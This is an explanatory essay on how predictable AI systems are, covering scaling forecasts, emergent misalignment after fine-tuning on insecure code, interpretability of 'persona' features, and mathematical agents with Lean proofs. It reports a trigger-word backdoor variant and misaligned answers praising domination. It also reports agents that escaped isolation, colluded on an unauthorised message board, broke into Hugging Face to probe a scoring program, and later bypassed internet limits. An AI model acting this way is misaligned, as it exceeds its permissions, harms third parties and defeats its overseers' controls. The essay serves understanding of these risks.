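Forecasts of the loss have held up well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted what share of problems GPT-4 would solve in most of a standard set of programming problems. It did less well where the trend among small models was misleading. On one test of judging whether a bet had been sensible, models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

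Average scores over many tests are easier to predict than scores on single tests. David Owen of Epoch AI, a research institute, found in 2024 that predictions across a tenfold increase in computing power were typically off by 6 percentage points for the average over a group of BIG-Bench tasks and by 18 points for a single task. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues re-examined published results and found that a simple trend from loss to test scores fitted in only 39 per cent of cases.

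People who forecast the date of a result have often been too cautious. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from professional forecasters for the following summer:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Small images under adversarial attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

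The forecasters made their largest error in mathematics, where models improved much faster than they expected. They slightly overestimated models' resistance to attacks. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experienced forecasters gave a 2.3 per cent probability that a program would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists in the field gave 8.6 per cent. Two companies' models reached that level in July 2025.

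These errors are consistent with the smooth curves. A loss curve shows the loss to expect from a given amount of computing power, but a forecaster also has to guess how much companies will spend, which new methods they will invent and how a lower loss will affect the score on a particular test. When Steinhardt's forecasters made their predictions, for instance, few people expected models to gain so much from writing out their reasoning step by step.

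### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Training a model for one narrow ability can also change its behaviour broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case, which they had found by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. Then they asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

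On eight such questions, about 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, meaning they went against what developers and users want. Some praised dictators, and others recommended crimes or said machines should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

They compared the result with two controls:

- When the examples contained secure code, the effect did not appear, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it.
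- When the examples contained the same insecure code but the user asked for it for a security course, the effect almost disappeared.

The second control is more revealing because the code was the same. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that only the implied intent differed. In another version of the experiment, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a certain trigger word. The resulting model gave misaligned answers mainly when that word was present, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger could easily have missed the problem.

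"Write insecure code" and "harm the person who is asking" both fit all 6,000 training examples, so the examples don't determine which the model should learn. The networks that predicted kidney injury were underspecified in the same way. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that earlier work found the broad solution more stable and lower in loss than the narrow one, so training tends to favour it.

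Researchers disagree about what changes inside the model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code wears away the model's earlier safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports the same effect in models that never had safety training, which suggests that the loss of that training is not the whole explanation. It also reports the effect after training on wrong answers in other fields.

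OpenAI's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal values that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model give more misaligned answers, and weakening it led to fewer. A small amount of further training on harmless examples, even on an unrelated subject, could reverse the effect. In some cases the researchers could use the pattern to detect a problem before it showed in the model's answers.

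The type of misalignment depends on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice gave directly harmful recommendations. The paper describes the cause of the broad effect as an open question, because supporters of each explanation have used different models and data. A fair comparison would test all the explanations on the same models and data.

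### How far people can read the inside of a model

Anyone with access to a model can print all its weights and every value it computes, but these are billions of unlabelled numbers. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a detailed attempt to explain such numbers. They trained a second network to imitate the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. This second network had far more units, but only a few were active at a time, and many responded to something a person could name, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers could then trace which units had contributed to an answer.

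One of their examples was 36 + 59. The model used two routes at once:

1. One route estimated the size of the sum. It combined "about 36" with "about 60" and arrived at a total in the low nineties.
2. The other route dealt with the last digits only. Its units had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The model combined the results. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

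Nobody had taught the model this method. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the method people learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The model had not calculated the answer that way. It had probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and to add from the many sums in its training text, and nothing in training forced its explanation to match its calculation.

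The units for last digits were also active in texts with no written sum, such as a list of references where the year of publication depends on the volume number. Someone programming addition would hardly have thought to use it there. To test their account, the researchers suppressed or activated groups of units and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

Cynthia Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here, because the imitation is inexact and leaves part of the calculation unexplained. Lindsey's team said the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt could take a person hours to work through.

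In 2026 several groups used related methods on emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looks for its cause in the model before fine-tuning. The researchers identified a small set of directions in the internal values, meaning particular combinations that rise and fall together, which training data from four unrelated fields had in common. They then ran three tests:

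| Intervention | Share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning while removing these directions from the internal values | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning while removing them from the weight changes only | 26.6% |
| No fine-tuning, but adding the directions to the original model | up to 45.4% |

The last row is strong evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthened something the model already contained. It also makes weakened safety training unlikely as the main cause, at least in this model. The third row suggests that restricting how the weights may change may not prevent the problem, since training evidently produced the same result in another way.

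Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where such patterns come from. They examined four open models and found that fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature in a normal model caused up to 62 per cent of its answers to be misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. To predict such stories, a model has to learn how villains talk, which again nobody specified. But people named the features after looking at examples, so a name such as "deception" may describe only part of what a feature does.

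MYCIN's builders got a complete record with much less work, because the rules its HOW command listed were the whole mechanism. The list left out the medical reasons for the rules, but people could ask the specialists who had supplied those rules, whereas no specialist can explain why Claude adds in two parts.

Removing the persona directions from a language model resembles deleting a faulty rule from an expert system. It worked completely in that experiment, but the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for.

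## Language-model agents in 2026: unexpected proofs and unexpected intrusions

A chatbot's misaligned answer has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it, but an agent's output can take effect unread because software carries out the commands that the model writes. In 2026 language models, some of them working as agents, settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. That July, several hundred agents broke into another company's computers during a test that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated.

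### The loop of model, tool and result

The model inside an agent still only predicts the next piece of text. A program around it, called a scaffold, turns the predictions into actions:

1. The scaffold gives the model the task and a description of its tools, such as a command line on a computer.
2. The model writes text that includes a command in an agreed format.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result, perhaps a list of files or an error message, to the end of the text.
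4. The model continues the longer text, usually with another command.
5. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out.

Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a program that stops because its price list is missing. The agent searches the disk, finds a file called "prices_old" and renames it. The program now runs, but with last year's prices. The agent's command followed from the error message and the search result, not from a rule someone had written about renaming files. A different search result would have led to a different command.

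*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an agent of this kind for mathematics. It has a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports how much time and money it has left. It can also keep notes and hand parts of the work to other agents. Adding these last two abilities to a basic agent did not change its accuracy on an earlier set of conjectures, so most of the agent's ability evidently comes from the model and the plain loop.

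A model with a command line can write and run programs, so its output space includes everything that programs on that computer can do. If the computer has an internet connection, the output space extends to other people's computers. The limits of this space depend on passwords, permissions and network settings outside the model, and a mistake in any of these can enlarge the space without anyone noticing.

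Long runs also give rare outputs more chances to occur. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of issuing a harmful command at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 5 per cent chance of issuing at least one in 500 steps. About 60 of 1,200 such agents would do so, but a tester who watched ten of them would probably see no harmful command.

### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. In August 2026, 652 were still open. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 of these that Bloom considered especially interesting and difficult. An agent receives each conjecture in the proof-checking language Lean and must prove or disprove it. Nobody had published a solution to any of them, so the models could not have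 memorised one.

Problem 1 on Bloom's website concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, but the largest number in the second is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. A disproof has to show that no fraction works, however small.

Epoch gave five models one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a version from before its release, solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five:

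| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Only Problems 74 and 126 were solved within the budget. Every successful attempt at the other three solved problems cost more than $300, so the official score of 3 per cent depends heavily on where Epoch set the limit. Epoch spent more than $220,000 on all the attempts, but most of the remaining problems were still unsolved after two to five attempts each.

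The score also measures the ability to write Lean, which can be harder than finding the proof. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. The written proof could cite a deep theorem that was not in Lean's library, so the Lean version had to include a proof of it. A model might therefore find a correct argument and still fail Epoch's test.

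Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the test began. By 29 October, the test's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, all produced by an unreleased model. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems, so about one in eleven led to a published result. The prompt, quoted in part in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), told the model to produce a full solution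 even if the problem was open.

OpenAI was clearly aiming for new proofs but could not know which ones it would get. The result that most startled mathematicians concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 states that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The manuscript proves that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier results had excluded only a region near real part 1 that narrows as the imaginary part grows. Ignoring smaller factors, the number of primes below x can then differ from the predicted number by at most x^(7/8). For x = 10^24, that is 10^21 out of about 1.8 × 10^22 primes. The full hypothesis would reduce this bound to 10^12.

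The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a person who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (quoted in Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving this result without also proving the full hypothesis (cited in Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

This proof has a Lean version, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. According to Leech and colleagues, 42 per cent of the 372 results, or about 156, had complete Lean proofs when they wrote. The others rested on written arguments. One of the most important manuscripts, on whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions, relied on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial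 Times article, reported that the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture was still unchecked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

Errors appeared within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a page of reports on research errors, records that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because one had a wrong sign and the other two used its construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, thezvi notes, as one would expect if the formal checks were working.

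Mathematicians have been slow to assess the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, without which nobody can judge what kinds of problem are beyond it.

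Poor writing makes the proofs harder to check. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean's central checking program, the kernel, confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. It cannot check whether the Lean statement means what mathematicians think it means, or whether an accompanying paper makes the same argument. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code and the paper did not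 correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two different proofs.

The Riemann hypothesis itself received a stricter check. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after volunteers had checked four things:

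- The statement of the hypothesis was the one already in Lean's mathematical library, which experts had examined.
- The code compiled without errors for dozens of people.
- Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he was presenting the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Five physicists were in a similar position with OpenAI's proof that Yang-Mills theory, the basis of much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. They confirmed in November that its Lean code addressed the right problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, as quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that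 a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

A Lean proof resembles the list of rules that MYCIN displayed, since anyone can inspect any step. But a doctor could read MYCIN's list in a minute, while reading the Riemann proof at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. People can be certain that such a result is right without knowing why it is true.

### The Hugging Face break-in

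Mathematical agents can surprise people harmlessly because a wrong proof damages nothing. But OpenAI's agents did real damage between 11 and 13 July 2026, while taking a cybersecurity test. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that they broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

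METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. OpenAI had intended about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic had also exploited the way its program awarded credit, but it could only write to that program's own records, while OpenAI's agents had tools that reached further.

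OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). But on 20 September an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models.

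### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Hand-written software can also act against its owner's wishes on a large scale. On 1 August 2012, an automated system at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, started sending orders the firm did not intend. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its October 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

The system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. Knight had written new code for a trading programme that began that day. The code reused a flag, an on-off setting that had once started a function named Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, where the flag still started Power Peg.

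Power Peg was supposed to send small orders until they added up to the customer's order. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares without retesting Power Peg. The function now received no signal to stop. For a customer who wanted 500 shares, it could keep buying 100 at a time without registering any of the purchases.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million. Its staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, because those servers then started running Power Peg too. Before trading opened, the system had sent 97 internal e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them.

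### Tracing the cause and repairing it

The SEC could trace Knight's losses to one server, one flag and one function. An investigator who ran the same code with the same orders could reproduce the fault. METR had far more readable evidence about the agents, but their messages and written reasoning do not show how the weights produced each command. Claude's account of its own addition, for instance, did not match its calculation. METR's conclusion about the motive is therefore an interpretation of behaviour, though 70,000 messages and files are a good basis for one.

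Power Peg caused so much damage because the results of its trades never reached it. It kept doing the same thing, and it could not have found another way to trade if someone had blocked its orders. The agents, by contrast, received a result after every command, so the model could use a failed attempt to choose the next one. They got past their isolation from each other and from the outside world, and no programmer had written a procedure for either step.

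To repair its fault, Knight only had to copy the new code to the eighth server and delete Power Peg. OpenAI had no such function to delete, but it could close the routes the agents had used, monitor the agents more closely and train the model further. It would then have to test whether the new model behaved differently in situations nobody had tried.

### Was it only poor containment?

One can argue that the break-in showed that the test was badly secured and revealed nothing new about neural networks. The agents could reach Hugging Face only because their isolation had failed. Rule-based software also does damage when nothing limits it. The SEC's case against Knight was largely about missing safeguards, and the agency fined the company $12 million for breaking a rule that requires brokers to have controls on the orders they send to the market.

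Epoch's mathematics test used tighter containment. The agents had no network connection, and only the text of their proofs left their part of the computer. Adamczewski and Bloom also planned for cheating. A separate copy of Lean checked the proofs in case an agent tampered with its own. The checker would also reject a proof of an easier statement or one that added the answer as an assumption.

Such precautions are easier to design when the permitted output is a single text file. An agent that answers e-mail or maintains a website needs a network connection and some passwords, so its owner cannot close every route. Its safeguards also have to hold against whatever the model tries next, and in July hundreds of agents were trying at once and sharing what they found. Knight's Power Peg function, by contrast, could only send more orders, so a limit on the value of the firm's trades would have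 stopped it whatever the fault was.

Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why about 700 of them joined an attack nobody had requested. Knight's case raises no such question, because its software executed its instructions exactly.
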